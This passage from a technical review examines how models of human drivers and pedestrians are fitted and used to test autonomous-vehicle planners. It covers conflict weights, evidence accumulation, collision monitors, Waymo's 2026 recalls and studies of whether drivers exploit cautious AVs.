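Here d_σ is the predicted distance in metres between the two vehicles σ seconds from now. The exponential is 1 when the vehicles would be in the same place, 0.61 when they would be 3 metres apart, 0.011 at 9 metres and below 0.0001 at 13 metres. In the recorded crossings the median predicted distance was 9 to 13 metres, so the conflict cost was almost zero whatever its weight w_c. Varying w_c from 10 to 1,000 typically changed the position error by 6 centimetres or less.

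The researchers then simulated conflicts in which the weight would matter. They took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles and shifted one vehicle in each pair so that the two would arrive within two seconds of each other. This gave 93 conflicts, far tighter than those in the recordings.

| Conflict weight w_c | Penalty for contact | Conflicts that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Original | 48% |
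| 100 | Original | 43% |
| 316 | Original | 28% |
| 1,000 | Original | 12% |
| 1,000 | Much stiffer | 0% |

With a higher weight, the simulated drivers adjusted earlier and braked more gently. Some still crashed at a weight of 1,000 because the original penalty for contact was capped, and drivers close to a collision were penalized less for contact than for braking. Only the stiffer penalty removed the last collisions. The steering weight, which also could not be determined from the recordings, mainly affected how sharply vehicles turned.

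Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating the identifiable parameters from recordings and choosing the others to meet safety and comfort targets. When they set both weights this way, the cross-validated error fell slightly, from 7.45 to 7.29 metres, so the recordings do not contradict the choice. But they chose a conflict weight of 1,000 because it prevents crashes, and had no evidence that real drivers are that careful. If a developer tests an AV among simulated drivers who never crash, the AV may look safe only because those drivers keep avoiding it.

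### Noisy perception and slow decisions

The fitted game includes a delay, but otherwise its drivers see perfectly and always find a good plan. Psychological models of road interaction start from the limits of human perception and decision-making. Many use evidence accumulation, in which a person gathers noisy evidence for an action until the total D reaches a boundary:

dD = v dt + σ dW

The drift v is the average rate at which evidence arrives, and σ dW is random noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, a pedestrian starts to cross when D reaches 1. If a car brakes clearly, v might be 0.5 per second, and the pedestrian would cross after about two seconds. If the braking is harder to see, v might be 0.25 per second, and the pedestrian would wait about four seconds. The delay therefore depends on how the situation develops, whereas a model with a fixed reaction time would give the same delay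 in both cases.

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, combined accumulation with noisy perception, theory of mind and game theory. They wanted to reproduce five behaviours that earlier studies had observed between drivers and pedestrians:

- Drivers speed up to deny a pedestrian priority.
- Drivers brake harder than necessary and stop short, which encourages the pedestrian to cross.
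- Pedestrians hesitate before crossing in front of a car that is yielding.
- Pedestrians also hesitate before crossing in front of one that is not.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

A simple model, in which each person maximises a payoff half a second ahead, produced only the third and fifth behaviours. The drivers' two signals appeared once the modelled driver looked further ahead and considered how braking or accelerating would change the pedestrian's choice; inferring the other person's intentions was not enough. Modelled pedestrians still did not hesitate in front of a car that kept going until their perception was made noisy. A pedestrian is as likely to overestimate the car's arrival time as to underestimate it, but overestimating it can be fatal, so it makes sense to slow down.

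The researchers then compared the model with 7,200 virtual-reality trials by 60 people. When the car yielded, people tended to cross either early or once it had almost stopped, and only versions of the model with both perceptual filtering and evidence accumulation reproduced this pattern. In a second experiment, 32 pairs of people took part as driver and pedestrian in 1,280 encounters. Without further fitting, the model predicted well how timing and a zebra crossing affected who went first. This is stronger evidence than a close fit to recorded paths, because the model reproduced particular behaviours in situations that had not been used to fit it.

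It still does not show that people reason this way. Markkula and colleagues acknowledge that a different theory might explain the same data. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) presents a model that does not assume rational players. Each driver keeps to a plan until the perceived risk of a collision passes a personal threshold, then makes a new plan. The model reproduced who merged first, the gaps drivers left and how they accelerated. An earlier paper, *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, argued that models need to go beyond game theory and the assumption that influence is one-way.

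A model can also be accurate about position and still be wrong about who goes first. Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025), in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, trained a simulated driver and pedestrian by trial and error. Adding limits on both vision and movement reduced the average position error from 5.17 to 2.87 metres at a real zebra crossing, although the researchers evaluated the model on the same crossings they had used to fit it. When the real car had gone first, the best version of the model usually had the pedestrian go first. The researchers set the collision penalty by hand at 40 points, about the same as the reward for getting across quickly.

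*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to traffic. Seven compared it with a fixed-threshold model, in which a person reacts as soon as a cue is strong enough. Five of these favoured accumulation, one found a partial improvement and one favoured the threshold. The evidence is not fully independent, because 23 of the 28 publications share an author with the review. Only ten publications tested an accumulation model on data or conditions not used to fit it.

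These models also have identifiability problems. Ignoring noise, doubling both the rate at which a driver gathers evidence and the boundary that the evidence must reach leaves the braking time unchanged. Bontje and colleagues warn that such trade-offs make it hard to attribute behaviour to one parameter, especially when there are few observations of each person.

### From ordinary traffic to rare conflicts

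A model that fits ordinary traffic well captures how drivers choose their speed, keep their distance and adjust to others who are behaving normally. This helps in predicting delays or making an AV's driving feel familiar, but it is little guide to how often someone fails to brake. None of the 90 pairs of vehicles in Khakpour's held-out recordings came within 2 metres of each other, measured between their centres. With so few pairs, the true rate of such close approaches could still be as high as 3 per cent. All the drivers were human, so the fit also cannot show how people would treat an AV that always or never yields.

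More recordings of normal driving would narrow the statistical uncertainty, but people may behave differently in an emergency. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, modelled a simulator experiment in which an oncoming car suddenly steered into the participant's lane. Most participants avoided the car when it cut across steeply or came only partly into the lane, but most crashed when it headed straight at them, even though they had the same amount of time to react.

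The modelled driver crashed in 82 per cent of runs of that version, partly because it expected the oncoming car to return to its own lane and was too unsure of the car's path to settle on an escape in time. The expectation that other cars will stay in their lanes is nearly always right in ordinary traffic, so recordings of ordinary traffic would only confirm it.

Schumann and colleagues then tested the model with the same parameters on a different emergency, in which a car turned into the driver's path at a junction. The model largely matched the human drivers again, which is better evidence about rare conflicts than any fit to normal traffic. But the other car followed a preset path in both experiments, so neither involved negotiation between drivers.

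The merging experiment that Siebinga's team modelled did have two people reacting to each other. Collisions occurred in 28 of 990 human trials and 29 of 990 simulated ones. The similar totals are encouraging, but the researchers treated collisions as edge cases and left them out of their main results. The participants also saw a top-down view of a simplified road on a screen, where a crash had no consequences for them.

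Bontje and colleagues report that in recorded rear-end crashes and near-crashes, drivers' response times depended on how quickly the danger became apparent, as accumulation models predict. But rear-end crashes usually involve one driver failing to react to another, so they provide less evidence about two drivers who each expect the other to give way. Until researchers have measured that case, developers can at least test an AV across the full range of values consistent with the recordings. In Khakpour's model, that means testing with simulated drivers who have a conflict weight of 10 as well as 1,000.

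## Which dangers do the models miss?

Testing an AV against simulated drivers with a wide range of conflict weights still misses some dangers. All those drivers have noticed the AV, and most of them deal with it one at a time, under rules that everyone accepts. On real roads, each of these assumptions is sometimes false, and a planner can then fail even if it has estimated every driver's preferences correctly.

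### People who have not seen the car

When an AV edges forward, its planner may predict that a pedestrian or another driver will slow down. But someone who has not seen the AV, because they are looking at a phone or their view is blocked by a parked van, has no reason to slow down.

Noisy rationality cannot represent this, because it makes mistakes rarer as they become more costly. A planner could instead include a separate chance that the person is not responding at all:

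P(goes) = a · P(goes | has seen the AV) + (1 − a) · P(goes | has not seen the AV)

Here a is the probability that the pedestrian has seen the AV. Suppose a is 99 per cent and half of the pedestrians who haven't seen the AV walk on. The chance that a pedestrian goes is at least 0.5 per cent, however bad a crash would be. If the penalty for a crash is a million times the benefit of going first, the AV should commit only if that chance is below about one in a million. It would have to wait, or move slowly enough to stop, until it had much better evidence that the pedestrian had seen it.

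*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) simulated an AV merging into a roundabout near a driver who kept the same steering and acceleration whatever the AV did, as a distracted driver might. When the AV's safety check relied entirely on a game-theoretic model of the driver, the cars collided in 25 per cent of encounters.

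A game-theoretic planner can sometimes cope with an unresponsive driver. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) ran such planners on one-tenth-scale cars at a crossing. When the other car held a constant speed, the AV gave way even if the researchers had made it the leader, because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed the benefit of going. But the other car moved slowly and predictably, whereas a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van gives the planner no earlier movement to extrapolate.

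### Two valid plans that do not match

A planner can cause a crash by misjudging a driver's reasoning level. Two planners can also cause one if each finds a valid equilibrium but the two equilibria differ. Kataria and colleagues tested this second danger by changing the roles they gave the two cars. The Nash planner treats the cars as equals, while the Stackelberg planner must be set to treat its car as the leader or the follower.

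| Planners in the two cars | Simulation | Scale cars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, equal starting positions | Both wait | Both wait |
| Stackelberg, one leader and one follower | Leader goes first | Leader goes first |
| Stackelberg, two leaders | One yields | Collision |
| Stackelberg, two followers | Not tested | Both wait |

Kataria and colleagues describe their simulated meeting of two leaders as safely resolved. But the simulation treated the cars as points, and their centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, far less than the width of either car. Cars with physical size would have collided. Kataria and colleagues attribute the collision between the scale cars to errors in sensing position and speed, but since the simulated paths would also have led to a collision, imperfect sensing may not be the main explanation.

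Two equal cars might get stuck because of how the published Nash algorithm breaks ties. The algorithm scores every combination of actions and keeps the best. If "I go, you wait" and "you go, I wait" score the same, it keeps whichever it checked first. If both cars ran the same code and each listed its own actions first, they would break the tie in the same way, and both would wait or both would go.

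A slight difference in speed or starting distance was enough to decide who went first, and exact ties are rare on real roads. Near ties are more common, and measurement errors matter in them. If two cars are both 20 metres from a junction and each overestimates the other's distance by half a metre, each will calculate that it is closer and should go.

A company can program its own cars to agree on who leads, but it cannot assign a role to a human driver. The scale cars also had trouble recovering from a wrong guess. When the other car approached quickly and then braked, the Nash car and the Stackelberg follower stayed stopped, and only the Stackelberg leader moved into the space that opened up.

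### Three or more road users

Most of these planners treat traffic as a series of two-player games, which can give a sensible answer for each pair but a bad one for the group. For example, drivers in many countries give way to traffic from the right at an unmarked crossroads. If four cars arrive together, one from each direction, the rule sets a clear order for each neighbouring pair, but nobody can go because every driver has to wait for the car on the right.

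The more dangerous case is when a person reacts to someone other than the AV. Suppose a road has two lanes in the same direction. A human driver in the lane nearer the kerb stops for a pedestrian, and the AV is in the other lane. The stopped car is not in the AV's way and the pedestrian has been standing still, so a model of only the pedestrian and the AV may predict that the pedestrian will keep waiting because the AV is not slowing. But the pedestrian is responding to the driver who stopped, and walks past that car into the AV's lane.

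Planners reduce traffic to pairs largely to save computing time. Kataria and colleagues' planner checks every combination of the two cars' possible accelerations. With ten options each, two cars have 100 combinations and five cars have 100,000. The slowest decision on the scale cars took 0.76 milliseconds, well under the 10-millisecond limit. A thousand times as many combinations would take about three-quarters of a second on the same computer. Kataria and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which games with several players appeared more robust than two-player games when someone broke a traffic rule, but took longer to solve.

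### Movements that people misread

When a car slows near a crossing, pedestrians usually take it as an offer to let them cross. An AV may slow for another reason, such as uncertainty about what the pedestrians will do. Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023), in *The Halting Problem*, studied publicly posted videos of Waymo and Tesla vehicles driving themselves. Some vehicles failed to yield, and others failed to go when people yielded to them.

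In one video, a family waiting at the kerb waved the car on. The car stopped beside them for 11 seconds, then began to move just as they stepped into the road, and they jumped back. If the planner was unsure what the family would do, stopping was the cautious choice, but it also led them to start crossing. People choose which videos to post, so the collection cannot show how often this happens.

A vehicle that slows early is a weaker sign of yielding if it often slows early without yielding. In an invented example, human drivers and AVs each yield in half of their encounters with pedestrians, and both slow early in 90 per cent of the encounters where they yield. Human drivers also slow early in 5 per cent of the encounters where they do not yield, while AVs do so in 60 per cent. A pedestrian who sees a vehicle slow early can then be about 95 per cent sure that a human driver is yielding,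 but only 60 per cent sure that an AV is. A pedestrian used to human drivers will therefore be too confident that the AV is yielding.

The follower model from 2016 cannot represent this mistake because it assumes that the human knows the AV's planned path. A planner can anticipate the mistake only if it predicts what people will infer from the AV's movements, including movements whose reasons they cannot see.

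### Planners trained against copies of themselves

In self-play, a planner learns by driving among copies of itself and receiving rewards for good outcomes. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained this way over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, without recordings of human drivers. The planner achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents.

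Copies of an AV can learn a convention that people do not share. Suppose two copies playing the game of chicken learn that the slower car always goes first. They never crash, and each gets an average payoff of 1 if it is the slower car half the time. Now suppose one copy meets a human who expects the faster car to go first. When the AV is slower, both go and each loses 100. When the AV is faster, both wait and each gets 1. The AV's average payoff falls from 1 to −49.5, and nothing in its training would have revealed the problem.

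Cusumano-Towner and colleagues varied the vehicles' sizes and reward weights, which makes such a narrow convention less likely. But one neural network controlled all the training partners, and none of them looked at a phone or waved another driver through. Benchmarks that replay human traffic only partly make up for this, because a replayed driver follows the recorded path whatever the AV does. A good score shows that the AV can drive around people's recorded movements, but not that it can agree with a person on who goes first.

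### People who set the rules

A game-theoretic model fixes the available actions and their payoffs before anyone moves. A police officer directing traffic can change both by forbidding drivers to go on a green light or closing an empty lane. A planner that treats the officer as a competitor for space will try to predict whether the officer will yield, when it should interpret the officer's directions.

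The robotaxi company Waymo had several failures of this kind in 2026. In one, a Waymo tried to pass a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a rolling roadblock as a police car with its lights on, weaving slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it there too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A planner that tracked only movement might have treated the police car as a slow, erratic driver with a gap beside it.

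Waymo's vehicles also repeatedly entered closed lanes. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

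On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Rivers reports that they appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo kept the vehicles off freeways while it worked on a permanent fix.

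The other recall concerned junctions where people direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision in which a Waymo was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. An instruction to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer, so the software has to retain the instruction while the officer is out of view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

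Earlier recalls involved related faults. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA in July, gives two reasons why the company's vehicles could drive at speed into freeway construction zones: they failed to recognise the zone, or they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is a failure of perception, which no planner can correct, while the second is a failure to weigh one danger properly against another.

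NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymos that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing lights, then drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether Waymo's software update had failed to fix this. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

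These incidents illustrate a class of problem, but they can't be traced to a published game-theoretic algorithm, because Waymo does not publish its planner in full and some of the failures began in perception. Such incidents can occur despite a good overall crash record. Waymo says its robotaxis have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure does not count a vehicle that enters a closed lane without hitting anything, even though construction workers rely on the lane staying empty. A software fault can also affect many vehicles at once, as happened with the three Waymos on Route 101.

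### Checking whether the model fits the driver

Any model of human behaviour will sometimes be wrong, so the AV needs to detect when a particular person does not fit its model. Tian and colleagues designed a safety monitor that does this during the encounter.

The strictest monitors guard against anything the other driver could physically do. They treat the encounter as a contest in which the human tries to cause a collision and the AV tries to prevent it. Working backwards from the collision, they find every situation in which the human could force one within a set time, two seconds in these tests. The calculation gives each situation x a safety value V, and at its centre is the expression

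max over u_R, min over u_H, of ∇V · f(x, u_H, u_R)

where u_R and u_H are the controls available to the AV and the human, f describes how the two cars move, and ∇V describes how the safety value changes as they do. The AV picks controls that raise the value and the human picks controls that lower it. Situations where V is zero or less form the unsafe set.

A monitor this strict intervenes often, because a nearby driver could nearly always swerve into the AV. Tian and colleagues keep the contest but narrow the range of human controls that the AV guards against. Suppose a car is approaching the AV's merging point at 10 metres per second and can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. It could cover 26 metres in two seconds, so if it is 23 metres away, it blocks the merge. If the model rules out acceleration, the car can cover at most 20 metres, and the AV can go. (This ignores the AV's own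 ability to get out of the way.)

How far the monitor narrows the range depends on how well the driver has fitted the model so far:

1. It compares the cars' recent movements with two Stackelberg games, one with the human as follower and one with the human as leader.
2. For each role λ, it considers three values of β, the number that sets how reliably people choose the better action. The values are 20, 1 and 0.1. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule: b′(λ, β) ∝ P(human's movements | λ, β) · b(λ, β).
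3. It averages the predictions from all six combinations and discards any future path for the human with a probability below 0.001.
4. It finds the most extreme acceleration, braking and steering in the remaining paths, and guards against everything within those limits.
5. It looks up the unsafe set for those limits, which the researchers computed in advance. If the human's car reaches the edge of that set, the monitor overrides the planner.

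When β is 0.1, the model treats all paths as almost equally likely. A strong belief in that value means that neither game explains the driver's behavior, not necessarily that the driver is irrational. The monitor then discards hardly any paths and behaves like the strict version.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor considers 100 paths and assigns a probability of 2 per cent to β = 0.1 and 98 per cent to β = 20. A path that neither game predicts has a probability of about 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so the monitor discards it. The AV now edges in, but the driver does not brake. If the chance of the driver not braking was 4 per cent under the games and 33 per cent under the β = 0.1 model, the probability that β is 0.1 rises to about 14 per cent. The discarded path now has a probability of about 0.0014, and the monitor guards against it again, even though the probability that β is 20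 is still about 86 per cent.

### How the monitor performed

Tian and colleagues compared their monitor with a strict one in simulated roundabout merges and motorway lane changes, with 20 encounters for each type of driver. The table shows how often each monitor overrode the planner, apparently as a percentage of time steps.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: strict | Roundabout: adaptive | Motorway: strict | Motorway: adaptive |
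|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the game model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the AV | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The adaptive monitor intervened much less often than the strict one when the driver's behaviour matched the model, and almost as often when it did not. Neither monitor allowed a collision, but 20 encounters without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

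The roundabout crashes described earlier came from a version that estimated the driver's role but not β. With the unresponsive driver, it overrode the planner in only 11.3 per cent of time steps because it kept using a model that did not fit the driver's behaviour. Another version estimated β but assumed that drivers ignore the AV. It had no collisions, but with cooperative drivers it intervened about as often as the strict monitor. The AV therefore needed both a model of how drivers respond and a check on whether they were responding.

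Tian and colleagues tested the monitor on human driving by replaying 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars, treating one car in each pair as the AV. The adaptive monitor's unsafe sets were significantly smaller than the strict monitor's, and it flagged significantly fewer interactions as unsafe. Some human drivers still entered situations that the adaptive monitor would have prohibited.

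The replay mainly measured false alarms, because the recorded cars could not react to an intervention and ordinary traffic contains few of the emergencies a monitor is meant to catch. False alarms can also be dangerous, since an AV that brakes when human drivers would carry on may surprise the driver behind or lead a pedestrian to cross.

### Surprises that come too late

The monitor learns from what the driver has already done, so it can react too late when a driver suddenly stops cooperating. In the merging example, the AV pulls out in front of a car 23 metres away because the driver has behaved like a follower. The driver then looks down at a phone and accelerates. After half a second, the car is less than 40 centimetres ahead of where it would have been at a steady speed, which is little evidence that anything has changed. The AV is already in the lane by the time the difference is obvious.

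Widening the guarded range at that point may be too late. If the cars are already inside the strict monitor's unsafe set, no manoeuvre by the AV is guaranteed to prevent a collision, although the driver may still brake. The simulations did not test this, because the distracted drivers ignored the AV throughout, which gave the monitor time to detect their inattention. A designer could set a minimum range that the monitor always guards against, but the monitor would then intervene more often.

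Tian and colleagues also assume that the AV always knows exactly where both cars are. In their 2026 experiments with scale cars, Kataria and colleagues tested planners with real sensors, though not the monitor from Tian and colleagues, and concluded that small errors in measured position or speed can change which action a planner selects. They recommend safety mechanisms that still work when the AV's estimate of the situation is wrong. The monitor would need the same protection, because it cannot guard against a pedestrian the sensors have missed.

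Its calculations cover two cars at a time, using five quantities: the relative position in two directions, the relative heading and the two speeds. A third car would add four more. With 50 grid points for each quantity, the table would grow from about 310 million situations to about 2,000 trillion. Checking each pair separately would keep the tables small but miss the pedestrian who walks out because another driver has stopped.

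The monitor also treats only collisions as dangerous. A monitor of this kind would therefore let a Waymo drive along an empty closed lane until the car came close to the workers the closure was there to protect.

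## Do drivers take advantage of cautious autonomous vehicles?

A reliable safety monitor makes an AV brake predictably when another driver moves into its path. Millard-Ball predicts that pedestrians will go first whenever a car is sure to yield, and this applies equally to a driver who wants the space in front of an AV.

Drivers exploit an autonomous vehicle (AV) when they drive more assertively around it because they expect it to give way. Researchers can look for this in gap acceptance, measured by how small a gap in traffic drivers will enter. If drivers accept smaller gaps ahead of AVs than ahead of human-driven vehicles, that would be a sign of exploitation, but they could also have other reasons for doing so.

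### Cut-ins ahead of Waymo vehicles

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, using a public dataset of nine-second recordings that Waymo's AVs made of the traffic around them. In 25,906 of these recordings, they found 706 cases where a human driver changed lanes into the space just ahead of the AV, and 3,172 where a driver cut in ahead of another human-driven car within 75 metres of the AV. The gap is the distance between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind when the first car enters the lane.

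| | Ahead of a Waymo AV | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gaps of 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gaps of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The median gap ahead of the AV was 2 metres shorter, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p = 5.76 × 10⁻⁸). But the effect is small, with the average gaps differing by about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = −0.22). In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the gap ahead of the AV would be shorter about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

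Drivers also did not squeeze in front of the AV as tightly as they could. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the AV than ahead of human drivers, and most gaps ahead of the AV were between 5 and 10 metres. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AV's reliable braking prevents the tightest gaps from lasting. Since they measured each gap at the moment of entry, this explanation holds only if the AV had already begun to slow down. Another possibility is that the AVs all drove alike, while human drivers varied more in how much room they left.

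### Problems with the comparison

Drivers cut in ahead of the AV at higher speeds, and often on faster roads. To check whether speed explained the shorter gaps, Alhuraish and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was still shorter ahead of the AV (7.51 metres, 291 cases) than ahead of human drivers (9.25 metres, 1,007 cases), so the speed of the car behind does not fully explain the difference. However, this comparison did not control for road type, traffic density or the difference in speed between the two cars.

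The difference in speed determines whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The car cutting in was usually faster, so it was pulling away. In 91 per cent of the cut-ins ahead of the AV, the AV was not catching up at the moment of entry. If the cars kept their median speeds, the gap ahead of the AV would become the larger of the two after about 2.3 seconds. Alhuraish and colleagues call the difference a "closing speed" and treat it as a sign that drivers expect the AV to accommodate them, but drivers may have accepted a shorter gap because it was about to grow.

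One of the reported measurements also contradicts its definition. The paper defines minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance during the whole lane change, which includes the moment of entry. It therefore cannot be larger than the entry gap in any single case, and neither can its median. Yet the reported median minimum distances, 12.10 metres for the AV and 13.21 metres for human drivers, are larger than the median entry gaps. One of the two measures may be the distance between the cars' centres instead of their bumpers, which would add roughly a car's length. If the entry gaps are wrong, the main result could change.

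The detected lane changes look too short. Their median duration is 0.6 seconds, barely above the detection software's half-second minimum, whereas the paper's example takes 2.5 seconds. Some of the detected cut-ins may therefore be something else, such as a car drifting within its lane.

The dataset also contains only the gaps that drivers accepted. These depend partly on which gaps were available, so researchers can't estimate the smallest gap a driver would take without knowing which gaps that driver refused. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that the AV's tendency to leave more room ahead may have affected the result.

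If drivers exploit AVs, cut-ins ahead of AVs should also be more frequent. The study found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers as ahead of the AV, but each recording contains only one AV and often several human-driven cars, so a count per vehicle would be more informative. The recordings are also old. Waymo introduced the dataset in 2021, and its cars have since become more assertive.

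Finally, the recordings show what drivers did but not why. A driver who cuts in close to an AV may be taking advantage of it, trying to reach an exit, or unaware that it is an AV.

### A field test with a fake self-driving car

An experiment can remove some of these differences by keeping the other car's behaviour the same. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) had 18 men drive their own cars on a quiet road in the Netherlands. (This Soni is not the co-author of the pedestrian experiment with OpenPodcar2.) The other car was always a Toyota Prius with the same professional driver. In six of each participant's ten runs, the Prius had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and its driver held the wheel low down.

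Each run began with the Prius approaching at 40 km/h while the participant waited to pull out. The participant lowered his hand at the last moment he would still have pulled out. The time between the cars at that moment is his critical gap, the smallest one he would accept. Before the last three AV runs, about half the participants read that the AV drove very safely and could predict what others would do, while the rest read that it could not always detect its surroundings.

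Participants had smaller critical gaps when the Prius looked like an AV, even before they read either description. In the group that read the reassuring description, the average critical gap then fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds (p = 0.042). In the group that read the warning, it fell from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds, which was not significant.

The evidence for an effect before the descriptions is weaker than it appears. The reported test statistic, 5.23, is larger than this type of test can produce with 18 pairs of averages, so the researchers apparently counted repeated runs by the same men as independent observations. The overall comparison, which includes the runs after the descriptions, does not have this problem.

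After the reassuring description, participants also pulled back in sooner when overtaking the AV, leaving 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. But they followed it no more closely than they followed the same car without the sticker. Soni and colleagues explain that the AV becomes responsible for keeping a safe distance when a driver pulls out or moves back in ahead of it, while a driver following the AV is responsible for that distance. The participants seem to have left smaller gaps only where they could rely on the AV to react.

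Since the Prius drove the same way throughout, the participants' beliefs about AVs must have made the difference. But a hand signal carries no risk, and nobody pulled out in front of an approaching car. Twelve of the 18 men worked in science, technology or engineering, and several had used driver-assistance systems.

An earlier German simulator study of 17 drivers (Trende et al., 2019) found that people in a hurry were more likely to take a gap at a junction when the approaching car was an AV. They had learned beforehand that the AVs drove so as to avoid collisions.

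### Studies that told drivers nothing

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, argue that such descriptions may explain why drivers took smaller gaps. They cite three studies that found no significant difference in gap acceptance when participants were told nothing about how the AV would behave. They found the same in their own simulator experiment.

In a simulator experiment, 30 people drove behind a slow car on a two-lane road and decided whether to overtake before an oncoming vehicle arrived. In one session, the participants believed the oncoming vehicle was an AV. In the other, the experimenter sat at a second, unconnected simulator and pretended to drive it. The same software controlled the vehicle in both sessions. Over 3,438 decisions, how often people overtook did not differ significantly between the sessions (p = 0.29).

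A null result can mean that a study was too small to find an effect, but this experiment rules out a large average effect. The reported estimate and its standard error imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that an oncoming AV raised the odds of overtaking by no more than about 12 per cent. For someone who overtakes half the time, that is at most 3 percentage points. The effect could still differ between people, and Mohammad and colleagues did observe such differences.

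But overtaking into oncoming traffic is a poor test of whether drivers rely on an AV to brake. The oncoming vehicle started at least 240 metres away, and its speed changes made no measurable difference either, even when it braked hard for two seconds. If people did not notice or rely on that braking, they had no reason to treat an AV differently.

Two of the three earlier studies concerned pedestrians. The third, *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles affect human drivers…* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022), tested 95 drivers in a simulator. When the AVs were recognisable, drivers took larger gaps ahead of aggressive AVs than ahead of defensive ones. They did not make the same adjustment for human-driven cars in the same traffic.

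In a later paper on the same experiment, *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) explain that the more assertive AVs stayed 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and the more defensive ones 3.5 seconds. Participants drove among them on a motorway and a regional road before reaching the junctions, so they could learn how the AVs behaved without being told.

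Reddy, Raju and colleagues then put the participants' gap choices into a traffic simulation. When the simulation left out people's adjustments to AVs, it underestimated the delay on the side road by up to 75 per cent. So under some conditions these drivers responded to AVs by waiting longer, the opposite of what we would expect if they were exploiting the AVs' caution.

People's expectations of an AV seem to affect the gaps they take, and these expectations can come from a description, a sticker or the AV's driving. The evidence does not support a rule that people take smaller gaps only when researchers describe the AV as safe.

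### Who goes first at a junction?

If drivers exploit caution, they should do so more with AVs that are more cautious. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) compared AVs from Waymo and Lyft in about 2,600 recorded conflicts at junctions where every approach had a stop sign. Lyft's AVs were more hesitant. When another driver crossed first, a Lyft AV reached the crossing point an average of 7.35 seconds later, compared with 4.68 seconds when both drivers were human. For Waymo, the figures were 5.33 and 4.08 seconds.

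Rahmani and colleagues also calculated which car would arrive first if both kept their current speed. Among drivers who went first, a larger share had been on course to arrive second when the other car was a Lyft AV than when it was a Waymo. The researchers conclude that people seemed to take advantage of Lyft's AVs more often than Waymo's.

The same pattern would appear, however, if the Lyft AV arrived first, hesitated and let the other driver go. The braking figures offer little support for the idea that people forced it to yield. In crossing conflicts, the greatest deceleration a Lyft AV needed to avoid a collision averaged 0.65 m/s², close to the 0.61 m/s² for human drivers in the same dataset. In merging conflicts, it needed slightly less than human drivers did. The two companies also recorded their data in different cities, so local driving habits may explain some of the difference.

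### Following more closely

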